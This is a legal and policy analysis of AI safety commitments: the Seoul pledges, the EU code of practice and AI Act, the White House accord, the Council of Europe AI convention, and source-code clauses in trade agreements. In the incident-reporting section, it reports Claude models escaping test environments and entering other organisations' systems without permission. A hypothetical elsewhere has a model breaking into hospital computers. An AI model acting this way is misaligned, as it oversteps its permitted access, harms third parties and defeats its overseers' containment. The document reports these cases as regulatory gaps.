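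The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the government's plans, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). People consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation, and wanted Geneva to go beyond declarations. The summit could start with the unfinished Seoul work on thresholds.

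## Company safety pledges, the EU code of practice and the White House accord

Government ministers agreed in Seoul to develop risk thresholds, but governments never finished them. The day before the ministers' agreement, a group of AI companies had promised to set thresholds of their own. The largest developers have since made two more sets of promises, in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) and the White House accord (September 2026). Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, signed all three.

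### The Seoul company commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

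Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

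The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that bind those governments. No such agreement sets a limit for AI models, but the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons are surely relevant. A US company would find it hard to defend a threshold that let its model give substantial help with making a nerve agent.

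The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to use internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something dangerous. They have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their safety work, but they did not promise an outside audit.

Nobody can enforce these commitments. Four developers had made an earlier voluntary promise, around the Bletchley summit, to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three had not given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

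The Seoul text also allows a company's approach to the commitments to "evolve in the future", provided the company publishes an update with its reasons. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the fourth, which contains the promise to halt. The three broad outcomes the companies promised to achieve are harder to change, but none of them mentions halting. A company can therefore argue that it may withdraw the promise to halt if it publishes its reasons.

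### The EU code of practice

The EU's code is similar but is backed by a statute, the AI Act, which is the EU's main law on AI. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations are presumed to fall into this category. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to meet these requirements.

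Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Under the safety chapter, a company defines measurable tiers of risk and decides in advance which risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets the limit itself, but it must justify that limit to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

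Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. This goes further than the Seoul text, but it requires only an evaluation of the model, not a general audit of the company.

Under the code, a company has two days to make a first report if its model may have caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

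Signing the code is voluntary, but companies subject to Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

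The fines are for breaking the Act. A signatory that ignores the code but meets Article 55 by other means has broken its promise but not the law. It has also given up its simplest way to prove that it complies with the Act.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). The company signatories were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg circulated the draft, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but did not sign.

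The accord asks for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The risks it watches for include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and it must keep its models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
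3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord's four layers include no risk threshold and no promise to halt, so it is weaker than the Seoul commitments in those respects, but it is stricter on outside checking. A good auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own framework, which the company's own account under the Seoul text would probably not reveal.

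The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date before anyone outside had assessed any of its controls.

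Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not law and has no mechanism for holding a company liable, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) explains. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted there, asked who would punish companies that failed to comply, though he also thought they could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn its steps into law.

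### What binds a company

The Vienna Convention's rules on conflicting treaties do not apply to any of these texts. A company cannot conclude a treaty, even when a president signs alongside it. In 1952, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that a 1933 agreement between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the British and Iranian governments, because it had settled a dispute between them. The Court held that it was only a concession contract between a government and a foreign company. The White House accord has even less claim to be a treaty, since every company that signed it is American.

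National and EU law therefore determine which promises are legally binding. The public can seldom enforce a published pledge under contract law, because the company has usually received nothing in exchange for it. A large customer that writes the developer's safety framework into a purchase agreement could sue over a breach, but a member of the public normally still could not.

Consumer law applies to some pledges. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to affect what consumers buy. A pledge to publish a framework by February is firm and verifiable, while a pledge to develop AI responsibly is neither. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can similarly act against deceptive claims.

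Securities law protects investors from materially false or misleading statements. A developer could be liable if it falsely told investors that outside experts tested every model before release. Courts usually treat vague assurances about safety as sales talk.

All these laws are much better at punishing companies for lying about their pledges than for abandoning them. If a company announces that it is dropping a pledge before doing what the pledge ruled out, there is little to sue over. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But they may still amend the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons.

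### A promise to halt and a careless rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to manage severe risks, so that it could reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the reduction, and conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google had written in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them.

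Suppose an OpenAI model crosses a threshold, the planned safeguards prove inadequate, and a rival has already released something just as dangerous. OpenAI should hold the model back under the Seoul commitments, but it might release it with weaker safeguards under the 2025 framework. This is not a conflict on Jenks's narrow definition, because OpenAI could satisfy both texts by holding the model back. It is a conflict on the wide definition, because the framework permits what the Seoul commitments rule out.

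No legal rule ranks a company's framework against the Seoul commitments. In practice the framework would probably prevail, because it is the document the company's staff apply. The Seoul text supports this outcome by allowing companies to define thresholds using "estimates of risk" and "other relevant risk factors". A company could then count only the risk it adds to what rivals have already caused, in which case the most reckless developer would raise the limit for everybody else.

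For a model on the EU market, however, Article 55 has no exception for providers whose rivals are careless. The code allows lighter evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, but the reference model's own risks must be acceptable.

Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

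Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone. The company also said that evaluation methods were not yet mature enough to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company probably could not implement the strictest security measures without government help.

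Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, told the same magazine that he worried about danger building up gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm. A fixed threshold at least forces a decision. A more basic objection is that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put a developer at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Anthropic's first argument is strong if rivals would carry on anyway, but every developer can say the same about the others, and if they all do, none will stop.

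Whether the change broke the Seoul commitments depends on the clause about evolving approaches. Anthropic published its reasons, as that clause requires, so it has a reasonable defence, though a weak one for anyone who took the words "at all" literally. The EU code, which Anthropic signed, is less flexible. For models within the code's scope, Anthropic still has to stop if it judges the risks unacceptable, regardless of its own policy on pausing alone.

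### Incident reports in Brussels and Washington

Suppose a Claude model causes serious and irreversible damage to a European power grid. Under the EU code, Anthropic must make a first report to the AI Office within two days. Under the accord, its internal team and auditor would report to a committee of its own board, and none of the four layers requires it to tell a government. California's law separately requires reports of critical safety incidents to the state, usually within fifteen days.

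There is no conflict under either definition. The accord does not forbid Anthropic from reporting to the EU or give it a right to stay silent, so Anthropic can meet all its commitments by reporting. The accord is voluntary and would not be a defence against an EU fine.

A real conflict would require an American rule that prohibits disclosures EU law requires. The federal government already reviews frontier models under an unpublished voluntary framework, which a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release in September 2026. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes a confidential process with priority access for the government. If officials classified a dangerous finding from such a review, American law could forbid a company to disclose what EU law required it to report. The company would then have to break one of the two laws unless the governments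 made an arrangement.

The EU reporting duty also has a gap. Mascellino notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so an intrusion that did no such harm might never have to be reported, even if it showed that the model had worrying capabilities.

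### Which layer controls which company

The table shows which promises some of the main developers made. The Seoul column counts only the original sixteen signatories, and the EU column shows each developer's position in August 2025.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
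| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Zhipu.ai | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The AI Act applies to all of these companies' models on the EU market, whatever the companies signed. Meta did not sign the code but is still bound by Article 55, as Zhipu.ai would be if it offered a model with systemic risk in Europe. Signing mainly affects how a company proves that it complies.

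Outside the EU, a developer's own safety framework matters most. California can hold the largest developers to their frameworks, but only to the current versions. The Seoul commitments gave companies a reason to write these frameworks but now do little to stop companies from weakening them. The White House accord adds outside auditors for its six signatories, including Meta, and its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

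None of the three layers firmly constrains a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use. The AI Act mainly applies once a provider places a model on the market. The accord covers training, but it empowers only the company's own staff, auditor and directors to object.

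## The Council of Europe AI convention and the EU AI Act

The AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of the most capable models. The EU also plans to use the Act to implement a treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225), which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, including every EU country. It is separate from the EU and from the Council of the European Union, the EU body in which national governments adopt laws.

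Unlike the summit declarations, the convention is meant to be binding, since its duties use "shall" and it has articles on ratification, entry into force and disputes. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political texts that inspired the negotiators, so a non-binding declaration helped prepare a treaty. But the convention and the declaration have different subjects. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it has no thresholds for severe risks. A model that helped somebody make a nerve agent would endanger the right to life, which the convention covers, but the report's examples are mostly about welfare benefits, credit, hiring, policing and border control.

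### Strict duties for governments, looser ones for companies

Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. If a city hires a company to rank applicants for social housing with an AI system, the convention covers the company's work as well as the city's.

For other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the main body of the convention (Chapters II to VI) to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a declaration, which it may amend at any time. The other measures need not include a law. According to the explanatory report, they can be administrative or voluntary, so a government could in principle point to company pledges, provided they really addressed the risks.

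Chapters II to VI of the convention leave a lot to each government. A party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use (Article 16). People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have procedural safeguards, a way to complain, and enough information to contest a decision (Articles 14 and 15). Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a party whose existing laws already meet them need not pass new ones.

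The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the convention does cover ordinary policing, as well as AI systems with both security and civilian uses, as far as their intended use is civilian.

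The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory is therefore mostly exempt, as it is under the AI Act. The exclusion might not cover a test in which the model broke into a hospital's computers and read patients' files. According to the explanatory report, once a developer makes a system available, the system's earlier design and development should in principle also comply with the convention.

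### One ratification out of five

The convention is not yet in force. Under Article 30, it takes effect three to four months after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June, according to a later Council of Europe notice (2026). On 23 October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still showed only the EU's ratification.

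The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. EU countries do not plan to ratify separately, so those three will have to come from the nineteen members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Even if four more signatories ratified this December, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

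Some websites wrongly report that the convention entered into force in 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November, and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed the convention, and France has neither signed nor ratified it.

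Until the convention enters into force, nobody can breach it. The EU and the other signatories have only the interim duty not to defeat its object and purpose.

### Older agreements, including trade agreements

Under the later-in-time rule, the convention would normally prevail over older agreements between the same parties. Article 27(1) largely reverses this by allowing parties that have "already concluded an agreement or treaty" on the same matters to keep applying it, as long as they do so in a way that is not inconsistent with the convention's object and purpose. The explanatory report says these agreements include "international trade agreements", which the article does not mention. The Council of Europe states at the start of the report that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

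Article 27(1) lets parties keep applying an older agreement if doing so is consistent with the convention's central aims, even if it conflicts with individual provisions. Suppose two parties agreed in 2020 never to require tests of imported software before its sale. That promise conflicts with Article 16, but the parties could probably still keep it if people harmed by the software could complain, obtain information and have an authority investigate. If they had instead agreed not to supervise foreign software at all, keeping that promise would defeat the convention's aims, and Article 27(1) would not protect it. Older trade clauses that limit regulators' access to source code fall between these two examples.

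Article 27(1) does not cover a trade agreement concluded after the convention, which has to satisfy the general rules on successive treaties and side agreements. The cutoff date is unclear, because "already" could refer to the convention's opening for signature in 2024, its entry into force, or the day on which a particular state joins. A trade agreement from 2026 could be covered only if one of the later dates counts.

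Articles 21 and 22 rule out readings of the convention that would leave people worse off. Under Article 21, nothing in the convention limits people's human rights under a party's national law or its other treaties. For example, a government could not use Article 27(1) together with an old trade agreement to excuse a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 22, a party may give people wider protection than the convention requires. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accordingly calls the convention a "common minimum standard".

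Article 22 removes only objections based on the convention itself. If a party's stricter AI rules break a trade agreement, its trade partner can still complain under that agreement.

### The disconnection clause

Article 27(2) is a disconnection clause. Parties that are EU members "shall, in their mutual relations, apply European Union rules" on the matters the convention covers. They must do so without prejudice to the convention's object and purpose, and the convention still applies in full between them and other parties. The same applies to parties outside the EU to the extent that EU rules bind them.

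Such clauses date from the late 1980s. The European Community, which later became part of the EU, was then adopting common rules on subjects its members were also negotiating in wider organisations. Two members that applied a Council of Europe treaty to each other could break Community law. A 1988 convention on mutual assistance in tax matters therefore required Community members to apply their common rules among themselves. The 1989 European Convention on Transfrontier Television went further and let them apply the convention to one another only where no Community rule existed.

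Other governments objected that these clauses divide a treaty's parties into two classes. All parties ratify the same text, but one group may replace it among its members with rules that the others did not negotiate and that the group can later change. Koskenniemi acknowledged in his study for the International Law Commission that outsiders might see this as a double standard.

The EU side replied in 2005, when the Council of Europe adopted conventions on terrorism, human trafficking and money laundering. The Community and the EU's member states declared that the clause merely reflected the powers that members had transferred to common institutions, and that it did not reduce the rights of countries outside the EU, because the conventions would apply to those countries in full. The 2005 clauses also contained a safeguard for each treaty's object and purpose, and the AI convention repeats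 it.

This reply works well for a tax treaty. If France and Germany exchange tax files under their own rules, Norway still receives every file it is entitled to under the treaty. The reply is less convincing for a human rights treaty, because each party mainly promises the others that it will treat people in its own territory properly. Nearly everything the EU has to do under the AI convention happens inside the EU, where EU rules apply. A party outside the EU would have to argue that the convention's "full application" towards it includes how the EU treats its own residents. The safeguard for the convention's object and purpose supports that argument.

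Article 27(2) does not currently apply to any EU member, because none of them is joining the convention. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the ratification, makes the EU the only party on the EU side. The decision's stated basis is that the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act and other EU legislation that only the EU has the power to conclude it.

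A dispute over votes could change this. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state, in the Conference of the Parties, where the parties will discuss how the convention is working. If it cannot get them, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join too. If they did, the disconnection clause would apply among all 27.

### Who applies what to whom

The table takes three pairs, with Sweden as the example of an EU state that deals with Norway.

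| Pair | Now | Once the convention binds the EU, the UK and Norway |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | The AI Act and other EU law | The same, with the convention binding both as part of EU law |
| The EU and the United Kingdom | The duty not to defeat the convention's purpose | The full convention, and older agreements that are consistent with its aims |
| Norway and Sweden | Internal market rules, including the AI Act if Norway has taken it on | EU rules as far as they bind Norway; otherwise the full convention, between Norway and the EU |

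France and Germany apply the AI Act, along with EU law on matters such as data protection and discrimination. Neither is a party to the convention, so neither can bring a claim against the other under the convention itself. It will still bind both, because Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) makes the EU's international agreements binding on its institutions and member states. If France thought Germany was ignoring the convention, it would have to take the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

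The United Kingdom and the EU would each owe the other full application of the convention. They could also keep applying their 2020 trade agreement within the limits of Article 27(1). Their duties might well differ for private companies, because the EU has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, while the UK had made no declaration by October 2026.

The UK could follow Ukraine, which chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. A company in Kyiv or London might then face much lighter duties than a competitor in Paris, without any party breaking the convention. But if the company sold AI systems in the EU, it would still have to comply with the AI Act.

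Norway is in the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's internal market to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. An EU law binds Norway only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. The AI Act is labelled as relevant to the EEA, but the label alone does not make it binding in Norway.

Where the AI Act binds Norway, Article 27(2) of the convention lets Norway and the EU side apply the Act to each other. The convention applies in full to everything else, and Norway's treaty partner is the EU, since Sweden is not a party. Norway has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, and its declaration does not mention the AI Act. According to the explanatory report, Norway would also owe the full convention to countries outside the EU arrangement, such as the UK, whatever EU rules it had taken on.

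The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to relations between states, so it does not directly govern the EU's side of these relations. A separate 1986 Vienna Convention contains very similar rules for treaties with international organisations. It needs ratification by 35 states to enter into force, and in October 2026 it was one short. Once in force, it would bind only the states and organisations that had joined it.

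The EU's treaty relations therefore depend on customary law, which leaves the same uncertainty about successive treaties and side agreements as in a dispute with the United States. Article 27 of the AI convention avoids some of this uncertainty by setting its own order of priority.

### The convention's rank inside EU law

Within the EU, the convention ranks above the AI Act. In a 1996 case about German dairy imports, the Court of Justice held that agreements concluded by the EU's predecessor had primacy over the laws its institutions adopted. This primacy rests on the rule now in Article 216(2) TFEU, under which the EU's agreements bind its institutions, including when they legislate. Only the founding treaties and law of equal rank, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, take precedence over these agreements. Once the convention is in force, judges will have to read the AI Act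 consistently with it as far as the wording allows.

The EU's documents seem to reverse this order. Under Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's decision, the EU implements the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In its declaration, the EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI of the convention to private actors "through the implementation of" the Act. A reader could conclude that the Act's requirements automatically satisfy the convention, and that the EU can lower the standard by amending the Act.

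That conclusion is wrong. The convention let the EU choose between applying Chapters II to VI to companies and taking other measures, and the EU chose to apply the chapters, which is the stricter option. Its declaration names the AI Act as the method for doing so. The declaration also cannot work as a reservation, which is a statement by which a party excludes or changes a treaty provision for itself. Article 34 permits no reservations except one designed for federal states. An international organisation also cannot use its internal rules to excuse a breach of a treaty, just as a state cannot use its national law. The word "exclusively" determines who implements the convention within the EU, and discourages member states from writing their own implementing laws on matters that the Act already harmonises.

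The EU can openly reduce its obligations for private actors by amending its declaration to choose "other appropriate measures". It would still have to address the risks those actors create, but it would no longer be obliged to the other parties to apply all of Chapters II to VI to private actors. It has no such option for public authorities.

The convention's higher rank will rarely help anyone challenge the AI Act in court. The Court of Justice normally annuls an EU law for violating an international agreement only if the agreement's nature allows this and the violated provision is unconditional and sufficiently precise. The convention's duty to adopt or maintain "graduated and differentiated" measures is unlikely to qualify.

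The Court took this approach in 2015, when it refused to test an EU regulation against the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to justice in environmental matters. Two years later the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found that the EU was not complying, and in 2021 the EU amended the regulation. The AI convention has no independent committee that could put similar pressure on the EU.

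### The digital omnibus

Less than two months after ratifying the convention, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), generally known as the digital omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The main change is a delay for "high-risk" AI systems. The Act's requirements for these systems include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. For systems used in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the requirements because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late and many national authorities were not ready.

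The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) points out that the duties on general-purpose models and the date on which the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcement did not change. So the delay does not affect the Act's rules for frontier AI.

Several other changes soften or narrow the Act. Companies now only have to support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough about it. AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. Most rules for AI in machinery will move to separate machinery legislation, which must provide a consistent level of protection.

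The omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems built to produce such material and systems that can foreseeably be made to produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

In the preamble, the legislators maintain that they are simplifying the Act without reducing its protection. This is hard to accept in the case of the delay, because a job applicant whom an AI system rejects in early 2027 has fewer safeguards than the original Act promised. The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk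 requirements, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, the same system would have had to comply from its first day.

This dilutes the AI Act's safety baseline, but it does not by itself put the EU in breach of the convention. The convention does not incorporate the Act's dates or forbid parties to weaken their laws. The EU breaches the convention only if, once the convention is in force, the EU's remaining laws fall below what it requires. The weaker rule on staff training, for instance, is compatible with Article 20, which only obliges parties to "encourage and promote" digital literacy. The delay also does not violate the EU's interim duty, because the high-risk rules can still begin later.

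A harder case would arise if the convention entered into force on 1 April 2027, eight months before the AI Act's rules for hiring systems apply. Suppose a company in Berlin uses an AI system that nobody has tested for bias to reject an applicant that summer. The EU could cite its directives against discrimination and its data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions and requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data. The EU Council's decision lists both among the laws that implement the convention.

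The UK, if it had ratified, could answer that Article 16 requires monitoring and documenting risks to all human rights, as well as testing where appropriate, and that these laws do not clearly require the system's developer to do this. The EU would probably have the better argument, because Article 16 leaves so much for each party to decide. Its case would weaken if it postponed the rules again.

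The EU is at greater risk of breaching the convention when public authorities use AI. High-risk systems intended for them have until 2 August 2030 to comply with the AI Act if they were on the market before the high-risk duties began. That date was already in the 2024 Act, although Cooley lists it among the new deadlines. The convention is strictest about public authorities and has no provision for a later start. If a welfare office were still using an undocumented system to detect fraud in 2029, the EU would have to show that some other law gave claimants the safeguards the convention requires.

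Once the convention is in force, the EU would probably breach it by abolishing the Act's high-risk rules without replacing them. The convention's standard therefore stays the same if the Act changes. But that standard is considerably lower and vaguer than the Act's, so the EU could weaken the Act a good deal without breaching the convention.

### Settling a dispute

A party that accused the EU of going too far could not take it to court without the EU's agreement. Article 29 only requires the parties to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can turn to the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but not binding decisions.

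If the convention entered into force with five parties and the Conference decided by majority, the 27 votes the EU demands would let it outvote the other four on a recommendation about its own conduct. The other parties can prevent this because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus.

The AI Act, by contrast, has regulators who can investigate and fine companies. A company in the EU will therefore follow the Act in practice, even though the convention ranks above it. The convention is more likely to matter in countries without a comparable law, such as Ukraine, where the government will have to decide which "other appropriate measures" are enough.

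## Source-code clauses in trade agreements and regulators' access to AI models

A regulator enforcing a law like the AI Act may need to inspect a company's software, and some trade agreements limit when it can demand this. The usual clause protects source code, the human-readable text of a program. Under Article 207 of the EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, neither side may demand that a person or company of the other side hand over the source code of its software or give access to it. Because the agreement is a treaty, a government that demands code anyway breaches international law unless an exception applies.

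### Why governments protect source code

Software companies wanted these clauses because some governments made them reveal their code before they could do business. Auffret (2023), in *Civil society proposals to reconcile trade rules with the need for regulatory action*, names China and Russia among the countries companies complained about, and says theft of intellectual property often followed disclosure. Trade officials call the practice forced technology transfer. A government might demand code while certifying a product and then pass it to a local competitor.

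Kristina Irion's *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) dates the first binding source-code clauses to 2018. One was in the CPTPP, a trade agreement originally among eleven Pacific countries. That clause protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The clause in the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), concluded the same year, has neither limit.

Irion points out that nobody accuses the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, yet they include the source-code clause in agreements with one another. They treat it as a model text, and each agreement that contains it strengthens their position in later negotiations with other countries. The EU–UK clause therefore does little to prevent forced technology transfer, the problem that inspired it, but it still restricts British and European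 regulators.

Supporters also tried to include the clause in a World Trade Organization agreement on electronic commerce. By 2022, 86 WTO members were negotiating. The EU, Japan and the United States favoured the clause, while China and some developing countries opposed it. The United States withdrew its support in October 2023 to leave itself room to regulate technology companies, and the text published in July 2024 has no source-code clause. A government's freedom to demand source code therefore depends mainly on the bilateral and regional agreements it has joined.

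### Algorithms and model weights

Developers write source code to train and run a frontier model, and training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A regulator with only the code would know how a computer processes a question but very little about what the model would answer. With the weights as well, the regulator could run the model on its own computers and test it without the developer watching.

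None of the agreements Irion examined defines "source code of software", so anyone interpreting the term has to start from its ordinary meaning, which is a program in a programming language. Irion concludes that this includes machine-generated code and algorithms written as code, but not the abstract methods behind them. The USMCA expressly protects "an algorithm expressed in that source code" and defines an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

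Weights fit this definition badly because they are numbers in a file that the program loads, and nobody writes them in a programming language. A developer could argue that the clause exists to prevent forced technology transfer, and that the weights are the most valuable thing a government could take. The International Court of Justice has accepted that the meaning of a treaty term can change over time, but "source code" is a technical term whose meaning has not expanded to include weights. Negotiators who want to protect all valuable technology can write that into the agreement, as the United States and Malaysia did in October 2025.

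Article 3.4 of the *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* forbids Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. An AI model's unpublished weights are almost certainly proprietary knowledge. The prohibition applies only to Malaysia, so American regulators can still demand the same things from Malaysian companies.

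### Routine checks and specific investigations

All these clauses have exceptions, and for AI safety it matters whether the exceptions cover routine checks before a model's release or only investigations of particular cases.

Article 207 has the broadest exceptions. It does not affect orders by courts, or by competition authorities dealing with a distortion of competition. A regulator may also demand code under laws that protect "public safety with regard to users online", if the regulator guards against unauthorised disclosure. The agreement's security exceptions and its general exceptions, for aims such as protecting health, also apply. Article 207 confirms that they extend to certification procedures. Certifiers normally examine a product before it is sold, so the exceptions can cover routine checks.

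Rules that give regulators access to source code do not automatically qualify for the exceptions in trade agreements. *Digital Trade* (Irion and Burri, 2024) explains that a government relying on the general exceptions has to show that its measure achieves a legitimate aim in the least trade-restrictive way. The security exceptions leave much more to the government's judgement, but they still require an objective link between the measure and security.

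Under Article 19.16 of the USMCA, a regulator may require source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against disclosure. An inspection does not have to follow an accident or suspicion, so a regulator could probably inspect one named model before its release. A law requiring the code of every model would be much harder to fit within this exception, because the inspection must be specific.

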